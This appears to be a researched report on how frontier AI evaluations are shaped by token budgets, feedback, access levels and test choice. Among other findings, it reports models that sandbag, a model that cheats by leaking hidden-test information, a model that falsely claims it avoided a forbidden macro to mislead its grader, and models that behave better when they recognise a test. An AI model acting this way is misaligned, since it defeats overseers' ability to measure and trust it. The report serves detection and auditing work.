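### What a larger token budget adds

The AI Security Institute has studied computing budgets in the most detail. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) draws on results from 12 models and seven benchmarks. The main experiment tested six of the models (three generations each from Anthropic and OpenAI) on the five benchmarks outside cybersecurity. All six models used the same simple ReAct scaffold, with 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt depending on the benchmark.

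Each model made ten attempts at every task. In five attempts, it received only a message that its answer had been saved. In the other five, it received feedback on whether each answer was right or, on the medical benchmark, how many points the answer had earned. The model could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, but the attempt ended if another model flagged it for repeating itself. The researchers then compared each model's score at the budget typical of published evaluations with its score at their own, larger budget.

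| Benchmark | Type of task | Typical budget (tokens) | Study's budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | Command-line work | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | About 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Changes to real software | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | About 1 |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | About 12 |
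| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in many fields | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | About 6 |
| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | About 0.1 |

The budgets grew by very different factors, so the last column rescales each gain to a tenfold increase, on the rough assumption that every tenfold increase adds the same amount. The TerminalBench gain is small because the budget grew by only about a third, and all six models were still improving when it ran out. HealthBench scores barely rose even though the budget grew more than 600-fold.

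The gain from a larger budget also depends on the starting budget. Published budgets for TerminalBench range from about 1 million to 7.3 million tokens, and the table starts from the top of that range. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a plain-language account of the same research, reports a gain of about 25% on the two software benchmarks when the budget rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens. An evaluator who stops at 1 million tokens therefore misses far more of the model's capability than one who stops at 7 million.

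The FrontierMath result is based on only 12 problems, so a gain of 11.7 points means solving between one and two more problems. The gain on Humanity's Last Exam is more reliable because it is based on 100 questions. Its size depends on feedback, since models gained 15.5 points when they were told whether their answers were right and 8.3 points when they were not.

McFadyen and colleagues treated a curve as level once a tenfold increase in tokens would add less than one percentage point. By that standard:

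- On HealthBench, all six models levelled off within the typical 16,000 tokens.
- On Humanity's Last Exam without feedback, five of the six levelled off somewhere between 64,000 and 5 million tokens.
- On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while the later ones generally kept improving at larger budgets.
- On SWE-Bench Pro, there was no clear pattern.

If a model's score stops rising as its token budget grows, the model may still not have reached its limit, because a different scaffold might use the tokens better. AISI suggests that extra computing helps most where a model can check its own work, for example by running code. A model giving medical advice can't test its answers this way.

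The two cybersecurity benchmarks came from earlier AISI tests, which always gave feedback. One has 71 find-the-flag tasks and allows up to 50 million tokens per attempt. All ten models tested were still improving at that limit. The other, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network and allows up to 100 million tokens. Three of the five models tested were still improving at that limit. The oldest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, probably levelled off because it could not complete the later steps, while the newest, Claude Mythos Preview, probably did so because it had already completed most of the attack. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, an earlier study of seven models, found no levelling off.

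Larger token budgets are affordable for one attempt but expensive for a whole evaluation. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security company Irregular, reports that about 8% of the institute's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An attempt with the 50-million limit cost about $10 on average and at most $60. At that average, five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550 per model. Each doubling of the budget adds about the same number of points, so each further gain of that size costs about twice as much as the last.

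The daily usage cap in the earlier example would allow an outside evaluator only two full-length attempts a day at this budget. If the evaluator ran shorter attempts instead, its lower score would be due to the company's cap rather than the limit of the model's ability.

Readers often can't check for this. McFadyen and colleagues looked at 61 published sources that report results on these benchmarks, and 42 of them gave no token budget.

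### Why fixed budgets understate newer models more

According to AISI, a larger token budget rarely changed the result of a cybersecurity test until late 2025. Models lost track of what they had done or failed to recover from mistakes, so extra tokens mostly added cost. Newer models make better use of a larger budget.

McFadyen and colleagues divided the progress between model generations into reach, reliability and efficiency. Reach is the share of tasks a model can solve in at least two separate attempts, reliability is how often it solves the tasks within its reach, and efficiency is how few tokens it needs to solve them. Newer models had greater reach on all six benchmarks in the analysis, which left out The Last Ones, a single task. They were more reliable on five and more efficient on four. Greater efficiency should make a fixed budget less restrictive, but much of the progress came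 from harder tasks, which tend to need more tokens.

AISI found that the longer a task would take a skilled person, the more tokens an agent needs to complete it. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week-long task billions. A fixed budget therefore runs out on the longest tasks first. This barely lowers an older model's score, because the model would have failed those tasks anyway, but a newer model that could have solved them also scores zero on them.

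AISI's estimates of time horizons depend heavily on the token budget. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a person would need, at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increases the estimate for the best recent models on find-the-flag tasks from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation, since the longest task takes a person 12 hours. Over the past year's models, the trend in time horizons is about 60% steeper at the larger budget, so evaluators with different budgets could also disagree about how fast AI is improving.

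AISI has still kept publishing results with a cap of 2.5 million tokens. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* reports that the cap keeps results comparable over time, and that without it success rates would be too high to calculate a time horizon. AISI found that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of the longest tasks even with the cap. A larger budget can't reveal much more ability on a test that a model has almost completed, so the evaluator needs harder tasks.

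### Feedback and repeated submissions

Letting a model submit several answers raised its score on all five main benchmarks. The average gain from the first submission to the best result ranged from 6.4 points on FrontierMath to 17.3 on Humanity's Last Exam. Feedback made the most difference on Humanity's Last Exam, where resubmission added 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without. Feedback also helped on SWE-Bench Pro, but McFadyen and colleagues found that it had no statistically significant effect on eventual success on the other three benchmarks.

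The study gave a model credit if any of its answers was right, even when the model received no feedback. A real user who doesn't know the answer would have to choose one. When only the first or last answer counted, scores fell on most benchmarks, especially HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. Scores did not drop on SWE-Bench Pro, because models kept their correct answers. Part of the gain from resubmission therefore comes from scoring only the best answer.

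Repeated submissions also give a model more chances to cheat. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same scaffold. The model sometimes put code in its intermediate submissions that exposed information about a task's hidden tests. METR estimated the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR discarded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR considered none of these a robust measurement. All three estimates came from one team's runs of one model, so teams' results can differ widely just because they score cheating differently.

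### Counting repeated attempts

Two teams can also get very different scores if one reports the average attempt and the other reports whether any attempt succeeded. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a task on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that it fails ten times in a row is 0.9^10, or about 35%. The chance of at least one success in ten is therefore about 65%, so the first team could accurately report 10% and the second 65%.

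This calculation works for a single task but not for the average of a whole benchmark. An average of 10% per attempt could arise in several ways:

- If every task has a 10% chance of success per attempt, the model will solve about 65% of the tasks at least once in ten attempts.
- If half the tasks have a 20% chance and the rest are impossible for the model, it will solve about 45%.
- If the model always solves one task in ten and never solves the others, it will still solve 10%.

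A reader who wants to convert one team's score into the other's needs the success rate on each task.

McFadyen and colleagues measured a similar effect by comparing one long attempt with ten shorter ones that shared the same total token budget. They counted a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. On HealthBench, where longer attempts had added almost nothing, splitting the budget raised the share of tasks solved from 50% to 78%. The share rose from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, but only from 67% to 70% on SWE-Bench Pro. Newer models tended to gain less from the split, and three of them did worse on FrontierMath because each short attempt had too few tokens for a hard problem.

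Counting repeated attempts is legitimate if a real user could also make them, recognise a success and tolerate the failures. Someone looking for a flaw in their own copy of a program meets all three conditions, since they can run ten attempts and keep whichever attack works. A patient who gets ten different medical answers can't tell which one is right. An attacker on a live network may get only one attempt if a failure alerts the defenders.

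OpenAI applied similar reasoning when it tested its o1 model on software repairs. It gave the model five tries per task but reported the average success rate of a single try, because a real engineer has to write the repair without seeing the tests that will check it. Counting the best of five would be reasonable if the engineer had those tests.

### What evaluators can't do in a short window

A larger computing budget can't fully make up for a lack of time. If the company permits it, an evaluator can run hundreds of attempts at once, but someone then has to read the failures, work out which ones came from broken tasks or a poor scaffold, fix the problems and run the tests again. Much of this work has to happen in sequence.

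METR's 2024 test of OpenAI's o1-preview provides the clearest account of an evaluation done in a short time. METR found that the model did no better than the best public model it had tested, but it could not confidently put an upper limit on the model's abilities. A small amount of work on the scaffold had raised performance substantially, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable. With more time, METR might have raised the score again or shown that further work made no difference.

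Thorough elicitation takes longer than some evaluators get. Starace notes that METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models in its time-horizon research, and put less effort into the others. An evaluator with one week of access, like the outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, could match that effort only by assigning several engineers.

There is good evidence that days of extra work can change a score, but much less evidence that a longer window changes an evaluator's conclusion. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) called their December findings on o1 preliminary and partial, but gave rapidly changing methods and a limited set of topics as the reasons. Their caution therefore isn't evidence about the effect of more time.

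AISI tested Mythos Preview twice, and in the later tests it became the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated network attacks. Anthropic had supplied a newer snapshot in between, so the improvement may have come from the newer snapshot rather than the extra weeks. To isolate the effect of time, one team would have to test a single snapshot with a fixed token budget and record its conclusions after one week and again after four. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

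One way evaluators have partly worked around a short testing window is to run fewer tasks and study each more closely. Kapoor and colleagues point out that a large sample is necessary for measuring average performance but not for finding out the most a model can do. With only a few tasks, staff can step in when a refusal or technical fault blocks the model, which would be impractical across hundreds.

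The other is to rely on what the company already knows. OpenAI gave METR a guide to setting up its own coding scaffold for the test of GPT-5.6 Sol. When METR's measurements proved unreliable, it used OpenAI's benchmark scores and the long-term trend in AI to conclude that the model was not far ahead of others. In its 2025 assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR also relied partly on OpenAI's statements about elicitation and the abilities it expected the model to have. This saves weeks of work but makes the outside assessment less independent. If the company has elicited its own model poorly, the evaluator may repeat the company's underestimate.

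## Do weights and fine-tuning access change what evaluators find?

Evaluators with more than black-box access may be able to retrain a model, read its activations or alter them during a test. These methods can reveal things that a model's outputs don't show, but experiments in 2025 and 2026 had mixed results on whether they help evaluators reach better conclusions.

### What each kind of access makes possible

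| Access | What the evaluator can do | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Set tasks, ask questions, try to break safeguards | Showing that a model can or will do something |
| Token probabilities | Read how likely an answer was, even if the model didn't give it | Measuring rates precisely, especially low ones |
| Fine-tuning | Train the model on examples of a task, or train away its refusals | Bringing out hidden ability |
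| Activations | Detect a concept inside the model, or change the activations and watch what happens | Finding what the model doesn't write down |
| Gradients | Search automatically for inputs that make the model fail | Finding rare failures and backdoors |

Token probabilities help most with rare behaviour. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous one-line answer once in 10,000 tries. The chance of seeing it at least once in n samples is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^n, which reaches 95% at about 30,000 samples. An evaluator with token probabilities can calculate the rate exactly, without sampling, by feeding in the dangerous answer and multiplying the probability of each token given the tokens before it. This works only for a wording that the evaluator thought of in advance. If the model reasons before it answers, the probability also depends on the reasoning, so the evaluator has to sample many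 chains of thought and average over them.

Fine-tuning can show whether a model lacks a skill or has it but withholds it. A few examples are rarely enough to teach a model a hard skill, so if its score jumps after training on one or two, it probably had the skill already.

Evaluators with access to a model's activations can use probes and steering. A probe is a small classifier trained to detect a concept in the activations. To build one for deception, an evaluator tells the model to make honest statements and then dishonest ones, records the activations for each, and trains the classifier to tell the two sets apart. To steer the model, the evaluator computes the average difference between the two sets and adds it to the model's activations during a task. If the model then behaves differently, the concept probably affects its behaviour.

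Not all of these methods require a copy of the weights. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) points out that an evaluator can do a lot, including steering, with access to individual layers of a model. Some companies sell fine-tuning through an API, so an evaluator may be able to retrain a model without seeing any of its internals.

### The 2024 argument against black-box testing

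In 2024, outside evaluators of closed models had little more than black-box access, as far as the public knew. Stephen Casper and colleagues, three of them from Apollo Research, argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that this was not enough. They gave several reasons:

- A finite number of questions can prove that a failure exists, but can't prove that no other question would cause one.
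- The evaluator's choice of questions biases the result.
- When a model explains its own decisions, the explanation often doesn't match how it reached them.
- An evaluator who sees only the final output can't test the model separately from its input and output filters.

The main example is sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its users. A black-box evaluator can check whether the model answers conservatives and liberals differently, but only on the questions the evaluator tries. A white-box evaluator could look for any trace of the user's politics in the model's activations. If no classifier could find one, that would be stronger evidence that the model doesn't adjust its answers to the user's politics.

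Casper and colleagues also noted that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from white-box work on other models. Researchers used the gradients of an open model to find text strings that broke its safeguards, and the same strings worked on the closed models. This is evidence that gradients help find attacks, but it also means that an evaluator can get some of that benefit without white-box access to the model under test.

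The paper surveyed what each method can do but did not compare evaluators with different access. In principle, extra access can't make evaluators worse, since they can ignore whatever they don't need. But their time is limited, and spending it on methods that don't work leaves less for methods that do.

### A test of access: the sandbagging exercise

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested how well evaluators could detect sandbagging with and without permission to train the models. One team prepared three honest models and two that performed below their ability on at least one test. A second team, of three or four people, had to work out which models were sandbagging.

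The second team had the weights throughout. For the first 160 person-hours, it could read transcripts, change prompts and run deception probes, but could not train the models or use gradients. It then had 80 more person-hours with training allowed. At the end of each phase, it estimated the probability that each model was sandbagging:

| Model | Truth | After phase one | After phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
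| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging on one hacking test | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |

The team judged one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. Tossing a coin for each model would get 2.5 right on average. The rules rewarded extreme estimates, so the team was probably less confident than its estimates suggest.

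In the second phase, the team took one transcript for each test in which a stronger model solved a problem correctly. It trained the suspect model on that transcript repeatedly, kept the version that improved the most, and checked how far the score had risen. Cedar's scores rose sharply, which exposed a model the team had earlier called the only one fit to deploy.

The same procedure led the team to drop its correct suspicion of Oak. The team had trained Oak only on examples from other tests, which did not raise its hacking score, and ran out of time before it could train Oak on an example from the hacking test. When Taylor and colleagues did so after the exercise, Oak's score rose by about 35 percentage points. The team also had no time to train Yew.

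Training on a single correct example from the same test restored full performance in every sandbagging model. But it sometimes raised the scores of honest models too. Baobab, which was honest, gained 10 points on a set of hard science questions, so the team continued to suspect it of sandbagging. The size of the gain was also a poor measure of how much ability a model had been hiding. On the hacking test, Oak gained far more from training than the 13 points it had been hiding.

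The improvement from one correct judgement to two is weak evidence about the effect of access. There was only one team, and in the second phase it had more time and already knew the models, as well as being allowed to train them. A cleaner experiment would have given a second team the same 240 hours without letting it train the models. The evidence that single-example training restores hidden ability is stronger, because the training worked on both sandbagging models and the result doesn't depend on the team's judgement.

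Fine-tuning access may be all an evaluator needs for a capability test. To find out whether a model can help with a cyberattack, the evaluator can train it on an example and measure the result. If the score rises, it doesn't matter whether the model had been sandbagging or earlier elicitation was poor. That distinction does matter when testing whether the model is deceptive, and fine-tuning access alone didn't let evaluators make it.

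The exercise also showed that evaluators can have the right evidence and not use it. In the first phase, the deception probes gave clearly raised readings on Cedar across many tests. But the team gave these readings little weight because it couldn't establish what the probes were detecting, and probes had also reacted to harmless habits in other models. To solve this problem, the team needed a well-validated probe rather than better access to Cedar.

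Taylor and colleagues warn that real sandbagging might be harder to remove. They directly trained their models to underperform, whereas a model that sandbagged for its own reasons might resist retraining. Some tasks, such as open-ended research, also lack correct examples to train on.

Black-box methods did better against models that were easier to catch. In a trial round with simpler models, the team caught one of two sandbagging models in 40 person-hours and raised no false alarms. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) report a clearer success at Anthropic in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They trained three models to sabotage the company's work but not to conceal it. An automated tester produced about 2,100 conversations with each of these models and two harmless ones. A human auditor then sorted all five correctly within two hours, using only what the models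 had written and done.

On its own, the automated tester exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had flagged incriminating conversations for the other two, but its average scores over thousands of conversations didn't reveal them. The auditor found them by reading the highest-scoring conversations. He did the same job in Anthropic's real pre-release audits, so his skill probably contributed to the result.

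### AuditBench and the tool-to-agent gap

The sandbagging exercise had one team and five models. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger comparison in *AuditBench*, with 56 models and an AI agent in place of the human testers. Each model had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations or subtly favouring Russia's interests, and was trained not to admit it.

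The investigating agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It could chat with the target in all 13 set-ups and had an extra tool in 12 of them. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. The agent investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. Because the investigator stayed the same, differences in its success rate measure how much each tool helped an investigator of that skill.

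| Tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Plain chat | 35.5% |
| Chat plus one of three extra sampling tools | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Chat plus one of the same three tools, run at scale by a helper model | 51.6% to 58.0% |
| Chat plus steering towards honesty (white-box) | 22.3% |

The three sampling tools get text out of a model in ways that ordinary chat doesn't. Prefilling supplies the first words of the model's reply. User sampling makes the model write the user's next message. Text completion gives the model raw text to continue, without any chat format. None of them helped when the agent used them itself, but they became the three best tools in the study when a helper model wrote many varied inputs and ran them all. All three count as black-box, but a company can block them in its API, so two evaluators with black-box access may not both be able to use them.

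The five white-box tools did worse than this, and how much they helped depended on how the researchers had trained the target. They did best on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing. On these models, the agent succeeded in 46.9% of runs on average with a white-box tool and 40.2% with plain chat. On models with the stronger training against confessing, white-box tools lowered the agent's success rate by three to four percentage points.

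Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools produced useful evidence when tested separately but did not help the agent find the behaviour. They call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three causes.

- *The agent underused good tools.* In two-thirds of the runs that offered text completion, it never tried it. When it used prefilling, it often supplied words that the model would probably have written anyway.
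- *Noisy tools distracted it.* Models that the tool steered towards honesty often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads. Similarly, when it received summaries from an automated tester, it questioned the target only about a third as often as it did with plain chat.
- *It failed to turn evidence into the right hypothesis.* One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that only passed the tests. A white-box tool found features related to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent went on asking generic questions about coding.

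Extra access can hurt an evaluator by distracting it. The agent could have ignored the steering tool and matched its plain-chat score, but it used the tool, and its success rate fell by 13 points.

White-box tools helped in some cases. On one model that was sceptical of AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with plain chat. It succeeded in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into features that people can label, and in 14 with an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. But two of the helper-run black-box tools led to 15 successes each.

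AuditBench may also favour black-box tools because of how its models were built. *How to train your model organism* (2026) found that black-box audits succeeded more often on models that readily put their planted bias into words, with a correlation of 0.79. Black-box tools could therefore do worse on models that hide their behaviour more thoroughly. On AuditBench's hardest models, black-box tools did lose most of their advantage, but white-box tools didn't do well either.

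A method that requires deeper access has since beaten AuditBench's white-box tools. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained about 600 variants of an open model, each with a known behaviour, and a single add-on that makes any variant describe its own behaviour. With this add-on, the agent succeeded on AuditBench in 59% of runs, compared with 44% for the best white-box tool and 53% for the next-best method they compared. But Sheshadri and colleagues had reported 58.0% for their best black-box tool, so the real lead over black-box methods may be tiny.

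Shenoy and colleagues also applied the add-on to the two sandbagging models from Taylor and colleagues' exercise. Those models described some form of sandbagging in 33.0% of their answers, compared with 15.8% for similar models that weren't sandbagging. That difference could justify a closer look, but the false-alarm rate is too high for a few answers to prove that a model is sandbagging.

An outside evaluator would find this method hard to use because it requires the right to train hundreds of variants. It also works best if the evaluator has a version of the model from before the suspect behaviour appeared. In two tests where the original model already had the behaviour, the share of answers describing it fell from 22–26% to 8–10%.

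### Do stronger investigators close the gap?

Haiku 4.5 was a weak investigator by the standards of late 2026, so a stronger model might benefit more from white-box tools. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested three much stronger investigators: Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They also studied odd behaviours that had arisen naturally instead of planted ones.

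In one example, the model Gemma 3 misread a short piece of code and gave the wrong range for a random number in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the code's two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake only once in 30 attempts, which showed that the misleading names had caused the error.

The investigator saw the original conversation and one such proposed edit, and estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. It could also use one of three tools for reading activations: a sparse autoencoder, an activation oracle, or a natural language autoencoder, which describes activations in plain English. None of the tools improved the predictions of any of the three investigators, and this was still true after Claude Fable 5 had spent a night optimising the prompts and settings for each tool.

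The tools usually detected both the cause and the behaviour, but almost never the link between them. The natural language autoencoder's descriptions explicitly linked the two as cause and effect for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that planted behaviours are easier to find because the training leaves something unexpected in the activations, such as a secret word that appears nowhere in the conversation. A natural behaviour usually depends on something already in the prompt, so nothing stands out. Success on planted behaviours may therefore overstate how much white-box tools would help with a real model.

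This experiment is a limited test of white-box access. The investigator could read activations but not change them, which ruled out steering. The experiment also used behaviours that a black-box evaluator can explain by editing the prompt and running the model again. White-box tools might still be more useful where no such check exists, such as when an evaluator wants to know whether a model's activations represented a prompt as a possible test even though its output didn't mention one.

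### When a model recognises the test

The strongest current argument for white-box access concerns evaluation awareness. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that evaluators should now assume that evaluation awareness is always present and affects every black-box result. If the company shares the model's chain of thought, a black-box evaluator can look for evaluation awareness there, but will miss any suspicion of being tested that the model doesn't write down.

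Apollo cites an experiment it ran with OpenAI on o3. Removing reasoning about being tested from the model's chain of thought raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such reasoning lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. o3 would therefore have looked safer than it was in a test it recognised. Editing the model's reasoning requires more than ordinary black-box access but doesn't require access to activations, so the experiment supports deeper access without showing that evaluators need full white-box access.

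The case for access to activations rests more on Anthropic's work. According to Apollo, Anthropic used probes and a tool that describes activations to look for evaluation awareness in Claude Mythos Preview. It found awareness that the model did not put in writing in 6.5% of cases, and written awareness in 0.8%. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signs of awareness in Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, some forms of misbehaviour increased.

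*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one of these tools, which starts with two copies of the model. The first copy writes a description of an activation, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards both for an accurate reconstruction, which pushes the descriptions to include what the activation contains.

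In Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*, researchers used the tool to look for evaluation awareness in Opus 4.6 on 16 evaluations. They took descriptions from 50 random points in each transcript and counted the transcript as showing awareness if any description mentioned a test. On 10 of the 16 evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts showed awareness. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test in writing. The rate was under 1% in real Claude.ai conversations from users who had opted in to training.

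Nobody can check these figures directly, because there is no independent record of what the model suspected. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead tested whether the measurement changed as expected. It rose when they steered the model towards believing it was in a test, fell when they steered it away from that belief, and tended to fall when they rewrote test questions to look more realistic. This is good evidence that the tool detects something related to evaluation awareness, but it doesn't establish how common that awareness is. In a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the tool detected awareness less often than the model expressed it in writing. The descriptions also contain false claims about the text, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trust recurring themes more than single details.

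The tool also found reasoning about grading that Mythos Preview hadn't written down. In one training task, the model was told not to use macros, which are shortcuts for repeated code. It used one anyway and added a line to the program stating that it hadn't. It didn't write why. The descriptions of its activations referred to a grader and to the false line as a way to mislead it. A careful black-box evaluator could have spotted the macro and the false line, but would have had to guess the motive.

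Karvonen and colleagues question how much such cases prove. They looked at four published examples in which the tool had suggested a cause for strange behaviour, and found that Opus could guess each cause from a description of the behaviour alone. The tool may still have saved time or made a guess more credible, but these cases don't show that it found causes a black-box evaluator couldn't have found.

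Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also ran a full audit of a model with a planted hidden motive. The model had learned of flaws in the system that scored its answers during training, and it was exploiting them. Auditing agents with the natural language autoencoder could identify this motive without seeing any training data. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* (Dubach, 2026) reports that they succeeded in only 12–15% of audits, four to five times the rate of the baselines.

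Training data could be more useful than activations in this audit, but only if the agents searched the right part of it. The planted documents were in the data from the first training stage. Agents that could search only that data often found them almost immediately, and the natural language autoencoder did not help them further. Agents that could search all the data did worse because they assumed the problem came from later stages and looked there. The steering tool had similarly lowered the AuditBench agent's success.

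White-box access helps outside evaluators most with evaluation awareness, since even a skilled evaluator can't read a suspicion that the model never writes down. *Position* (2026), a paper on the limits of behavioural testing, uses the term "audit gap" for the difference between what laws presume evaluators can verify and what their access lets them verify. The European code of practice already includes activations, gradients and token probabilities in the access that a company's own evaluators should have where appropriate. Apollo wants outside evaluators to get equivalent access by default, including any steering that the company uses to make a model less aware of tests. As an evaluator, Apollo would benefit from such a rule, but the request is reasonable. If a company reports that its model behaves worse when steering suppresses its awareness of a test, an outside evaluator needs the same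 steering to check how much worse.

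## Do evaluators still disagree when they all have the weights?

Some developers publish their models' weights, so every evaluator has the same access to the model. This removes a major cause of disagreement, but evaluators' results still differ widely. Their other access conditions may also differ, because only the developer knows the training data and a richer team can afford longer attempts.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro: two months behind or eight?

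In April 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of a preview version of its model V4 Pro. CAISI evaluated it the same month and concluded that it was about eight months behind the best American models, roughly level with OpenAI's GPT-5. CAISI added that, by DeepSeek's own figures, the model was about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which had come out about two months earlier.

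CAISI inferred the two-month figure from DeepSeek's scores. DeepSeek itself estimated in its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), that the model trailed the frontier in reasoning by "approximately 3 to 6 months". CAISI did not mention this estimate, so the disagreement looks larger than it was.

CAISI turned test scores into months with an approach inspired by item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The probability that the model solves the task is

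p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

A model's odds of success on a task, p / (1 − p), equal e^(θ − δ), where θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. If the two are equal, the model has a 50% chance of success. Dividing one model's odds by another's on the same task cancels the difficulty and leaves e^(θ₁ − θ₂), so this ratio is the same on every task. CAISI fitted the abilities and difficulties to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. Evaluators don't have to run every model on every test, because the tasks that models share are enough to put them all on one scale.

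On CAISI's scale, each 200-point increase triples the odds of solving a task. V4 scored 800 and GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the comparison, scored 1,260. GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were therefore about 12 times as high as V4's (3^(460/200)).

The same ratio can mean a large or a small difference in success rates. On a task that GPT-5.5 solves half the time, V4 would succeed about 7% of the time. On one that GPT-5.5 solves 99% of the time, V4 would still succeed about 89% of the time, so most of the gap doesn't show up on easy tests.

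V4's score has a margin of error of 28 points. The American frontier gained about 460 points in the eight months or so after GPT-5, so 28 points is about two weeks of progress. Random error can't explain the difference between two months and eight.

### Which tests produced the gap

To rule out a mistake in how it was running the model, CAISI repeated one of DeepSeek's own tests. It measured 90% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and DeepSeek had reported 90.1%. The disagreement therefore came largely from which tests each side chose. These are the scores on CAISI's tests, starting with the two held-out ones:

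| Test | Questions | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | Held-out | 79% | 63% | | 46% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs) | Held-out | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | Public | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | Public | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Public | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
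| FrontierScience (science) | Public | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | Public | 100% | 92% | 90% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | Public | 96% | 95% | 93% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | Public | 99% | 94% | 92% | 96% |

On the five science and mathematics tests, V4 was either ahead of Opus 4.6 or one point behind it. An evaluator who used only those five would have agreed with DeepSeek's figures. The longer lag comes from the other four tests, especially the top three in the table. V4 trailed Opus by 14 to 17 points on those three, and DeepSeek's report included none of them.

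The overall score also depends on how CAISI weighted the results. It gave five domains equal weight, and only one of V4's tests, ARC-AGI-2, covered abstract reasoning, so that test counted about as much as all three mathematics tests together. The method assumes that one number can describe a model's ability in every domain. That assumption fits V4 poorly because the model is close to the frontier in competition mathematics but far behind in hacking.

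DeepSeek also reported unflattering results. In its own table, V4 came last of six models on Humanity's Last Exam with tools and was almost 18 points behind Gemini 3.1 Pro on a test of factual knowledge.

### What held-out tests add

Unlike DeepSeek, CAISI had the questions in PortBench, an unpublished test that CAISI built. The ARC-AGI-2 questions are less secret, because a few third parties may have seen them.

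Training on a test's questions can inflate a model's score, a problem called contamination. Held-out questions protect against this. DeepSeek could have trained V4 on a public test, but not on PortBench, because its questions are held out.

Open weights also make it easier to keep test questions secret. CAISI ran V4 on cloud servers it had set up itself, so it didn't have to send DeepSeek any questions. To test closed American models, it has to send its questions to an outside service.

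The same pattern appeared with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. Z.ai placed the model's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) put its overall ability near that of GPT-5.2, which was six months older. GLM-5.2 was about 4 points behind Opus 4.6 on the public SWE-Bench Verified and about 18 points behind on PortBench.

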